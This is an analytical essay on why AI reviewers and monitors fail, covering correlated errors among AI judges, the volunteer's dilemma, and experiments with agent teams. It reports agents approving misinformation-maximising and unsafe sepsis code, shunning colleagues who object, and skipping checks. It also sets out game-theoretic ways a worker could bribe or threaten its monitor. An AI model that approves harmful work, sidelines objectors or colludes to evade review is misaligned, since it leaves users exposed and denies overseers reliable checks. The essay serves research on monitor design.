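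Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist in all but degenerate cases. If the other verifiers are honest, a verifier that has done the check earns most by reporting what it found, and its expected pay at least covers the cost of checking. A verifier that skips the check cannot expect to gain. The payments still work with some collusion and some error in the assumed probabilities.

These guarantees depend on the other verifiers being honest, so they don't rule out an equilibrium in which nobody checks. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the share of cheats stays below a known limit, that everyone knows how likely a verifier is to see each kind of result, and that verifiers make mistakes independently. The last assumption is unlikely to hold for AI reviewers.

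### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI models can agree on a wrong verdict without any incentive to do so, because they share blind spots. The correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always make the same ones. If the correlation for the bank's two honest reviewers is 0.25 instead of 0, they agree on 86.5% of changes instead of 82%, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them a score of 0.25 instead of 0.205. An operator who picked pairs of reviewers by this score would favour those that make the same mistakes.

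*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

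*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. The measure, CAPA, is (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)/(1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>), where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from independent models. Two reviewers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of verdicts if they were independent. If they agree on 91%, their CAPA is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and for whether they give different wrong answers.

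Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They had nine AI judges score other models' answers. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The relationship remained significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

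For the bank, the main danger is that both reviewers approve the same faulty change. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the reviewers miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of faulty changes, the share that both miss is:

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

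If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both reviewers when their errors are independent, and 3.25% do when their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 with public weights, judge the same claims. On one dataset of simple factual statements, fewer than 3% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false. On three other datasets, the share ranged from 8% to 37%. An operator who treats agreement as proof could therefore be wrong about more than a third of the accepted claims.

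Asking models about opposite claims can reveal some of their shared errors without ground truth. For example, 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so if two models each accept both claims, they have made the same error. On the three harder datasets, this test showed that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

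### How many independent judges a panel is worth

An operator might hope to cancel out errors by adding more judges. If *n* judges are equally reliable and each pair has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single judge. With *m* independent judges, it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

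*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As the number of judges *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent judges *m* approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the judges' errors. If *r* is 0.25, averaging any number of judges reduces error no more than averaging four independent judges would.

| Judges on the panel | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
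| 9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 4 | 2.6 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured something close to the last column. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their average error correlation was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time.

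The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number of independent judges was also about two when the task was to choose the better of two answers.

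Panels of judges with correlated errors can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet it did better than any single judge in it. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, a very large panel would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges if they all came from one family and at most 2.9 if each came from a different family, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

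Pairing reviewers from different model families does little to stop them from missing the same fault. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' probes judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its models came from the same family.

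False agreement changed so little partly because it also depends on how often each model is wrong. Suppose the bank's two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They would then miss the same 4.2% of faults. Replacing one with an equally accurate reviewer from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3%. But if the new reviewer missed 15% of faults, the overlap would be 4.3%, slightly more than before. Mixing families is therefore worth trying when the available models are about equally accurate, but the bank would need to test them on changes with known faults to find out.

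## Why adding monitors can reduce checking

A reviewer that knows others will see the same change has a reason to leave the reading to them, so the bank could add reviewers and end up with less checking. The calculations about panels did not account for this because they assumed that every judge examines every item.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for a whole group. Suppose *n* of the bank's reviewers receive the same change, and each gains *U* if at least one of them checks it, perhaps because they all share the blame for failures. A reviewer who checks loses *K*, which is less than *U*. Each reviewer would like someone else to check the change, but would rather check it than have nobody check it.

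A lone reviewer always checks, since it gains *U* − *K* by checking and nothing otherwise. With several reviewers, suppose each skips the check with probability *q*. A reviewer that checks earns *U* − *K* for certain. One that skips earns *U* unless all the others skip too, so on average it earns *U*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>). Reviewers will mix the two choices only if both pay the same, which requires *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *K*/*U*. The chance that nobody checks is then

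*q*<sup>*n*</sup> = (*K*/*U*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>

If checking costs a fifth of what it secures (*K*/*U* = 0.2), the results are:

| Monitors | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 18% |

As the group grows, the last column approaches 20%, which is *K*/*U*. Beyond two monitors, the average number of checks stays nearly the same, but the checks are spread less evenly, so some changes get three or four and others get none. The monitors don't benefit from extra colleagues either, because each is indifferent between checking and skipping and so earns *U* − *K* on average, the same as a lone monitor.

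Diekmann linked this outcome to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act. The psychologists Darley and Latané described this tendency in 1968.

The game also has equilibria in which one reviewer always checks and the rest never do. If the one that checks stopped, it would lose *U* to save *K*, and if any other reviewer started, it would incur *K* and gain nothing. Identical reviewers that cannot communicate have no way to choose which one checks, but the bank can choose for them. In this game, naming one reviewer is enough, without any bonus or threat.

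### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on the monitors being identical, on their not communicating, and on a check never missing a fault.

If reviewers review one after another and can see whether an earlier one has checked, the last will check whenever nobody else has, because *K* is less than *U*. So the earlier ones can safely leave the check to the last, and somebody always checks. This works only if the last reviewer can see the check itself. If it sees only "approved" from a colleague that read nothing, it will skip the check too.

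A second check is worth more when the first can miss a fault. Suppose each check catches a share *d* of faults, independently of the others. By the same reasoning, the chance that a fault gets past everyone in a group of *n* reviewers is (*K*/*dU*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>. With *d* at 80% and *K*/*U* still 0.2, a lone reviewer misses 20% of faults, two miss 6%, five miss 18% and sixteen miss 23%. With these values, a group does worse than a lone reviewer only when it has eight or more members. Adding a second reviewer would help less if the reviewers' errors were correlated.

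When there are two reviewers, each one's chance of skipping the check depends on how much effort checking takes the *other*, an odd result much like the penalty paradox. If *K*/*U* is 0.1 for one reviewer and 0.3 for the other, the first skips the check 30% of the time and the second 10%, even though the first finds checking easier. In practice, the reviewer that finds checking easier seems the natural one to make responsible for it.

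### Volunteers in the laboratory

People's behavior partly matches this theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of various sizes play the game. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the prediction. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding random noise to the players' choices, because a large group then has a good chance of including somebody who volunteers against their own interest.

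*The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (2021) reports an experiment that also contradicts the theory on this point. People in need received help sooner and more often when the group was larger. A model with both altruistic and selfish bystanders accounts for the result.

*Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) tried to measure how many people are altruists. In each round, everyone in a group except one member received $10. Any of those who received the money could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the remaining member would get $10 minus that sum, and only the first volunteer paid. People who volunteered at the first possible instant, when someone else might have done it for them, evidently wanted to be the one who helped. They made up 15% of participants when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and 36% when it cost $1 and the experimenters announced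 who had paid.

A minority like this doesn't change the chance that nobody checks in small groups, but lowers it substantially in large ones. Suppose 15% of monitors always check and *K*/*U* is 0.2. In groups of up to ten, the other monitors check just enough less to keep the chance that nobody checks at the value given by the formula. In larger groups, the 15% already check more than the equilibrium requires, so the rest stop checking altogether. The chance that nobody checks is then 0.85<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 7% for sixteen monitors instead of 18%.

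It is unclear how much this would help the bank. If its reviewers are all copies of one model with the same instructions, they may not include a minority willing to check, though randomness in their output could have a similar effect.

### Two people watching one machine

The players in a volunteer's dilemma know what they would give up by helping, but what a monitor gives up at work is less explicit. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone.

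Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. The participants watched an automatic system diagnose 144 reaction chambers while doing two other tasks, and could verify each diagnosis by opening the raw data. Half worked alone, while the other half learned that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

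People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Each pair checked 125 different diagnoses between them, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked as many as the people working alone, and chosen independently which ones to check, a pair would have covered about 137. The partners also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. The two groups reported similar motivation, so asking monitors how hard they were trying would not have revealed the difference.

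The automatic system in that experiment never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which it did. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. Those who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, so the pairs did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

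People can also check less when they work one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in sequence. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A programmer who reviews code changes after a good AI reviewer is in the same position.

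The experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched blurred images of circuit boards for defects by moving a small window that sharpened the area beneath it, and the software recorded which areas they uncovered. Half the students received boards on which the robot appeared to have already marked defects. In the final block, the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and those working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of every board.

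The students working after the robot may have paid less attention because a partner had already looked. But they had also gone through three blocks without seeing an unmarked defect, while the others had been finding defects throughout, so the rarity of remaining defects could explain some of the difference. In either case, the record of what they uncovered did not show how well they had looked, just as an AI agent's log of opened files does not show how well it read them.

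Some studies found no loafing or did not measure it. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka and others in which pairs made as many monitoring errors as individuals. The second person therefore added no safety, but the experimenters did not measure how much each person checked. In another study, people who packed gift bags with a human or robot partner performed as well as they did alone. That result may not apply to monitoring, because a skipped check is harder to notice than an unpacked bag.

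The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear facility could make it less secure. Engineers duplicate parts because independent parts rarely fail together, but guards are not independent because they know about one another. According to Cymek and colleagues, Sagan calculated that if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three are better than one person, but larger crews become worse.

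For example, suppose a lone guard stops 90% of intruders and each additional guard lowers every guard's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three guards together stop 94%, four stop 91% and five stop 83%. The 15-point drop is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since having one partner reduced checking by a quarter in the chemical-plant experiment.

### Giving one party the decision

Some theorists define diffusion of responsibility by who could have prevented an outcome, rather than by how hard anyone tried. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call a party responsible if at some point it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose the bank releases a change only if two reviewers approve it. If a faulty change goes out, both reviewers are responsible because either could have blocked it, and each can blame the other.

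Suppose instead that one approval is enough, and the first reviewer approves the faulty change. The first reviewer could not have been sure of stopping it, because the second might have approved it anyway. Once the first had approved it, the second had no say. Nobody is responsible, and Jiang and Naumov (2025) call this a responsibility gap in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*.

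Naumov and Tao prove that when two parties decide in turn, each knowing the earlier moves, they can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them decides alone. With more parties, the procedure must at some point give the whole decision to one of them, though which one can depend on the earlier moves.

The order in which people act can also determine who is responsible. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, a dance competition disqualifies a team of one woman and two men unless she wears the same colour as at least one of the men. If she chooses first, each man could match her, so both are responsible for a mismatch. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible, because she could match either man. The bank could similarly let several reviewers comment and then have one named reviewer make the decision.

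These theorems are about blame. Requiring two approvals for a change diffuses responsibility in Naumov and Tao's sense, but it is safer than requiring one if both reviewers read the change. We need evidence about how reviewers behave to know whether they would.

### Teams of AI agents that approve one another's work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants who exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. In two others, they wrote software, and each coder needed another coder's approval. Every task set a business goal against an ethical one. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics.

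Reviewers in the software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In one run, a coder wrote a news recommendation method that maximised misinformation. The coder who had to approve it had written a more balanced method, but approved the misinformation-maximising one without mentioning the conflict.

In another run, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that moved likely misinformation to the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the articles this team's program recommended, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. In the consultancy, some agents objected to unethical proposals, but the others ignored the objectors and then stopped emailing them.

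Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and in one software task but stayed the same size in the other software task.

### Nine agents against one

Srinivasan and colleagues later returned to the two software tasks to look for the cause. They gave each task to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

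One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients it treated. The other task was to write a program that picks 50 news articles, with at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. The safety score for this task was the share of chosen articles that were not misinformation.

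The table shows how many points the plain team's safety score was below the single agent's:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So an operator could not predict a team's behaviour from how its model performs when working alone, or even from how the team performs on another task.

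No form of review that Srinivasan and colleagues tested reliably closed the gap on either task. They tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Two other changes worked better, especially together. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and free to edit any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, these changes and a group chat raised the plain team's safety score by the following number of points:

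| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54 | 79 | 54 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 23 | 16 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 38 | 7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | −1 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 16 | 5 | 19 |

The lead and document together closed the whole gap for four models and most of it for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview gained 84 points, and no score can exceed 100%, so its plain teams' programs treated at most 16% of sepsis patients on average.

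The ethics lead was much less useful on the news task. Averaged over the five models, it raised the safety score by 1.5 points, while the document raised it by 5.3 and the two together by 8.5. The single agent's advantage on this task was 12.4 points. On the consultancy tasks, an ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to raise Opus 4.1's proposals above the single agent's standard. Naming a responsible monitor is therefore a promising remedy, but the evidence comes mostly from two of the three kinds of task.

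### How much the missing checks explain

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent in the run had tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it caused harm, and tried to fix it. Although any of a team's nine agents could have taken these steps, Mythos Preview's plain teams on the sepsis task were less likely than its single agents to test the program, to discover harm, and to try to fix the harm they discovered.

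A mediation analysis estimates how much of a difference in results is associated with a difference in behaviour. Across the five models, the single agents' sepsis scores were 24 points higher than the plain teams'. Comparing runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repair reduced the gap to 4 points, so these three behaviours account for 84% of it. They also account for 76% of the gain from the safety lead, but only 6% of the gain from the document. The document apparently made coders more cautious within their own parts of the program without making anyone test the whole program.

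On the news task, the same behaviours account for 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance. Agents in the plain teams discovered harm in only 7% of runs on this task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements, so the safety lead did cause the improvement in scores, but they did not assign testing or fixing. A run in which the agents happened to be more cautious might have had both more tests and a better score. The AI annotator also had each run's final result before it read the transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for quotations in some runs than in others.

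The goals also conflicted by design. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases in the test data costs at least $1,445 per patient, well above the $1,000 limit, so a team may have scored low on safety because it chose to save money, not because it failed to check. On the news task, the safety goal was impossible even without the business goal, because only 45 of the test articles were genuine and any full list of 50 had to contain at least 10% misinformation. These experiments therefore don't measure how much a team loses when careful checking would satisfy every goal. All five models also come from one company.

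### Leaving it to others or keeping to the task

Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause diffusion of responsibility, but that term could describe two explanations. In the volunteer's dilemma, each agent would check if it were alone but skips the check because another agent might do it. Alternatively, each agent may do only the task it received, with no agent assigned to test the whole program. The number of other agents would then matter only because dividing the work among more of them makes each task narrower.

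Srinivasan and colleagues observe that agents in teams tend to stay within their assigned tasks, and that this can be sensible. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' code without being asked can do damage.

The explanations make different predictions about some remedies:

| Remedy | If agents leave it to others | If agents keep to their tasks | Sepsis result |
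|---|---|---|---|
| Make one agent responsible for the whole system | Works | Works | Worked on most models |
| Make every coder responsible for the whole system | Little effect | Works | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Let the agents talk in a group chat | Works if they agree on who checks | Little effect | Helped mainly two models |
| Tell each agent that someone will examine its own checking | Works | Little effect | Not tested |

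The second row is the best evidence for the volunteer's dilemma. Srinivasan and colleagues told all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, even in another agent's code. One agent with this duty usually closed the gap, but eight agents with it did not. However, the two conditions differed in more than the number of agents. The manager assigned the duty to the single agent, the safety lead, whereas the eight coders received it in addition to their instructions to write parts of the program. An agent that puts its assigned task first could neglect the extra duty even if it had no colleagues.

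Other evidence favours the narrower explanation. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored lower on ethics than single agents, so dividing the work seems to have mattered more than the number of colleagues. The false all-clears that Wu and colleagues found also depended mainly on the number of logs to read. None of these experiments varied how burdensome checking was for an agent, so they don't test whether the volunteer's dilemma explains the results.

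Narrow assignments probably explain most of what happened in the plain teams, and the volunteer's dilemma may explain why making everyone responsible did not help. A better test would give several agents the same single job, checking the whole program, and tell only some of them that others have it too. If the agents who are told check less than the agents who aren't, they are leaving the checking to others. The Berlin experiments with people had almost this design.

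Under either explanation, the bank should name one reviewer, but what else that reviewer needs depends on which explanation is right. If agents leave checks to one another, it may be enough for everyone to know who is responsible for checking. If they keep to their own tasks, the reviewer also needs an explicit assignment to test the whole payment system and permission to change code that other agents wrote. The wording of the assignment matters. In another of Srinivasan and colleagues' arrangements, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do, but no agent was assigned to look for problems. This did not reliably close the gap.

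Naming one reviewer also has a drawback when checks are imperfect. A lone reviewer that catches 80% of faults misses 20%. In the earlier example, two reviewers that each sometimes leave the work to the other would miss about 6%, and two that always read would miss 4%. If the bank can afford a second reviewer, it should therefore keep both and examine each one's checking separately. The people in Berlin stopped loafing when they expected to be examined this way.

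## Monitors with a stake in the verdict or a bias towards the worker

A reviewer solely responsible for a change can't leave the reading to colleagues, but the writer also has only that reviewer to win over. If the reviewer depends on the writer for income, or hopes for an easy review in return, it may read the change thoroughly, find the missing line in the bank's software, and approve the change anyway. A reviewer biased towards the writer may do the same even with nothing to gain.

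### When the worker can pay the monitor

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of bribed monitors in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal relies on a monitor, who sometimes obtains proof of something the worker wants to hide. The monitor can conceal this proof but cannot forge it. In the simplest version, the monitor earns *R* for reporting the proof, and the worker gains *G* if the monitor stays silent. If *G* is larger than *R*, a bribe between *R* and *G* leaves both better off than an honest report would, so the monitor takes the bribe and conceals the proof. The principal can prevent this by raising *R* to at least *G*.

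In the inspection game, a writer lost 8 points if caught shirking and gained 2 if not, so the reviewer's silence was worth 10 points to the writer. The reviewer also earned 10 points for a catch, so no deal could benefit both. Raising the penalty to 18 would make silence worth 20. The writer could then give the reviewer 15 points to stay silent, leaving each 5 points better off than if the reviewer had reported the shirking. Reports of shirking would disappear, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the heavier penalty had worked.

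Raising the reward above the penalty lets the writer and reviewer profit from staging faults. If the bank pays 21 for each catch while the penalty stays at 18, the writer can shirk on purpose, let the reviewer report it, and share the 3 points of profit. No reward in this game prevents both kinds of deal. The pair can profit from hiding a fault if the reward *R* is below *g* + *P* (the writer's gain from shirking plus the penalty), and from staging one if *R* is above *P*, so at least one deal is always profitable.

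The bank therefore needs evidence from outside the pair or a way to make it harder for the two to strike a deal. For instance, it could keep the reviewer's reward secret so that the writer does not know how much to offer.

The payment can also be a reward in training. Suppose a developer trains the writer and the reviewer together and rewards both for each change the bank releases. If the reviewer honestly rejects a change, neither receives the reward, so the reviewer has a reason to approve it even if the writer offers nothing.

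### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many organisations let workers choose and pay their own monitors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

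Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

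Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. The difference therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, not from the new system attracting more honest people.

The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. It also cannot fully separate collusion from shirking, because an auditor who never takes a proper measurement has to invent a number, and the most convenient number is one that pleases the client. Central payment would remove the reason to please the client, while repeat measurements would also expose an auditor who had measured nothing.

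The drop in emissions is the strongest part of the evidence because it shows that the new system did more than improve the regulator's records. The plants evidently expected honest reports to have consequences.

### Traded leniency

Monitors who take turns checking one another can collude without paying each other or proposing a deal. Suppose the bank's two agents review each other's changes. Reporting a fault earns the reviewer 10 points once, but it ends the partner's leniency, which is worth 2 points in every later round. If there is a 90% chance after each round that the bank will pair them again, the future leniency is worth 18 points on average (2 × 0.9/0.1), so the reviewer stays silent. If the chance is 80%, the leniency is worth only 8 points, and the reviewer does better to report.

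Frequent changes of partner therefore help prevent monitors from trading leniency. An agent that keeps no record of earlier rounds can't return favours either, but many teams of agents keep shared files or memories of past work.

People seem to fear giving offence more than they hope to earn favours. The business school ESMT Berlin describes research on a community whose members evaluate one another for promotion. Members took part in evaluations more often when their own was approaching, but less often when their verdict might offend someone or decide the outcome. They directed negative evaluations at inactive members and at cases where the result was already obvious.

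The researchers found no evidence that members courted active peers with positive evaluations. However, members whose strategy was to avoid the cases where an honest negative verdict mattered most were more likely to win promotion. A principal who looked only at how many evaluations each member completed would have rated these members highly.

### Retaliation against monitors who report

A worker can also silence a monitor with threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse a game in which the monitor sees any misconduct without effort, so shirking is not involved. The principal first announces how often it will investigate after a complaint and how often without one. The worker then announces how it will punish the monitor and decides whether to misbehave. The worker sees whether the principal investigates, but not whether the monitor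 complained.

If the bank investigates only after complaints, the writer knows from any investigation that the reviewer complained. The writer can therefore threaten to punish the reviewer severely if the bank investigates. The reviewer then stays silent, and the bank doesn't investigate. The writer never has to carry out the threat, and so loses almost nothing by making it.

The bank can remedy this by also investigating some changes that nobody complained about. A reviewer that complains can then plausibly deny it. A writer that wants its threats believed must sometimes punish a reviewer that kept quiet, which also hurts the writer.

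Suppose the bank investigates a share *a* of changes after a complaint and a smaller share *b* of the rest. When an investigation finds careless work, it is worth *v* to a reviewer that complained and a lower amount, *u*, to one that stayed silent. If the writer inflicts harm *r* after every investigation, complaining earns the reviewer *a*(*v* − *r*) on average and silence earns *b*(*u* − *r*). The writer can therefore silence the reviewer only by threatening harm greater than

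(*av* − *bu*)/(*a* − *b*)

This threshold depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the information content of an intervention. The closer the two rates are, the less an investigation reveals about who complained, and the larger the threat has to be.

For example, let *v* be 1 and *u* be −4, because passing a change that turns out to be careless embarrasses the reviewer. A writer gains 10 points from careless work, loses 24 if it is investigated, and loses 4 for each point of harm they inflict. A careful writer loses nothing from an investigation.

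| Investigated after a complaint | Investigated without one | Harm the writer must threaten | Writer's average gain from careless work and a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 25% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 6 | −2 |

The bank investigates fewer complaints under the last policy than under the second, but only the last policy deters careless work. Ignoring half of the complaints makes each investigation less revealing, which more than doubles the harm the writer has to threaten. The writer would do no better without a threat, because the reviewer would then complain and careless work would again lose the writer 2 points on average (10 − 0.5 × 24).

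The reviewer is still useful under this policy, because without complaints to act on, the bank would have to investigate about 42% of all changes at random to deter careless work, rather than 25%. But the bank still has to investigate a quarter of its careful writers' changes, which takes time and may annoy the writers.

The bank can learn little from a lack of complaints, because it could mean either that nobody is careless or that every reviewer is afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose an experiment that distinguishes the two without any hard evidence. The principal first finds a ratio of *a* to *b* at which monitors are willing to complain, then raises both rates in the same proportion. Since the ratio stays the same, the monitors remain equally willing to complain. If complaints fall from 30% of changes to 12%, at least 18% of changes must have come from writers who were careless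 before and became careful. The share that was careless at first may be higher, because some careless writers may not have drawn complaints or may not have changed.

Their general model also allows for malicious monitors, who gain when an honest worker is investigated. But it assumes that threats are credible, and a writer whose threat looked like a bluff would find it harder to silence anyone.

People retaliate in many ways. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention officials whose colleagues shun them and block their promotion, and police officers who inform on colleagues and are then sent help slowly. They also cite research suggesting that Kenyan communities kept quiet about serious corruption in a World Bank programme for fear of losing later projects.

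They give eBay as their example of a monitoring system ruined by retaliation. Buyers and sellers rated one another, and 99.1% of the ratings were positive, though that figure alone could also mean that most sales were satisfactory.

Teams of AI agents can do something similar. In the simulated consultancy that Shen et al. studied, agents stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical objections. This is a mild form of shunning, although there is no evidence that the agents meant it as punishment.

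### Accounting firms that reviewed one another

From the late 1970s until 2002, American accounting firms that audited listed companies oversaw one another. Every three years, each firm had another firm review its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The reviewed firm chose and paid the reviewer, and a Public Oversight Board funded by the profession supervised the programme.

No large firm ever failed one of these reviews. In late 2001, Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report as Andersen's client Enron was collapsing in an accounting scandal. The next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave the task to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Each year, its inspectors visit every firm with more than 100 listed clients.

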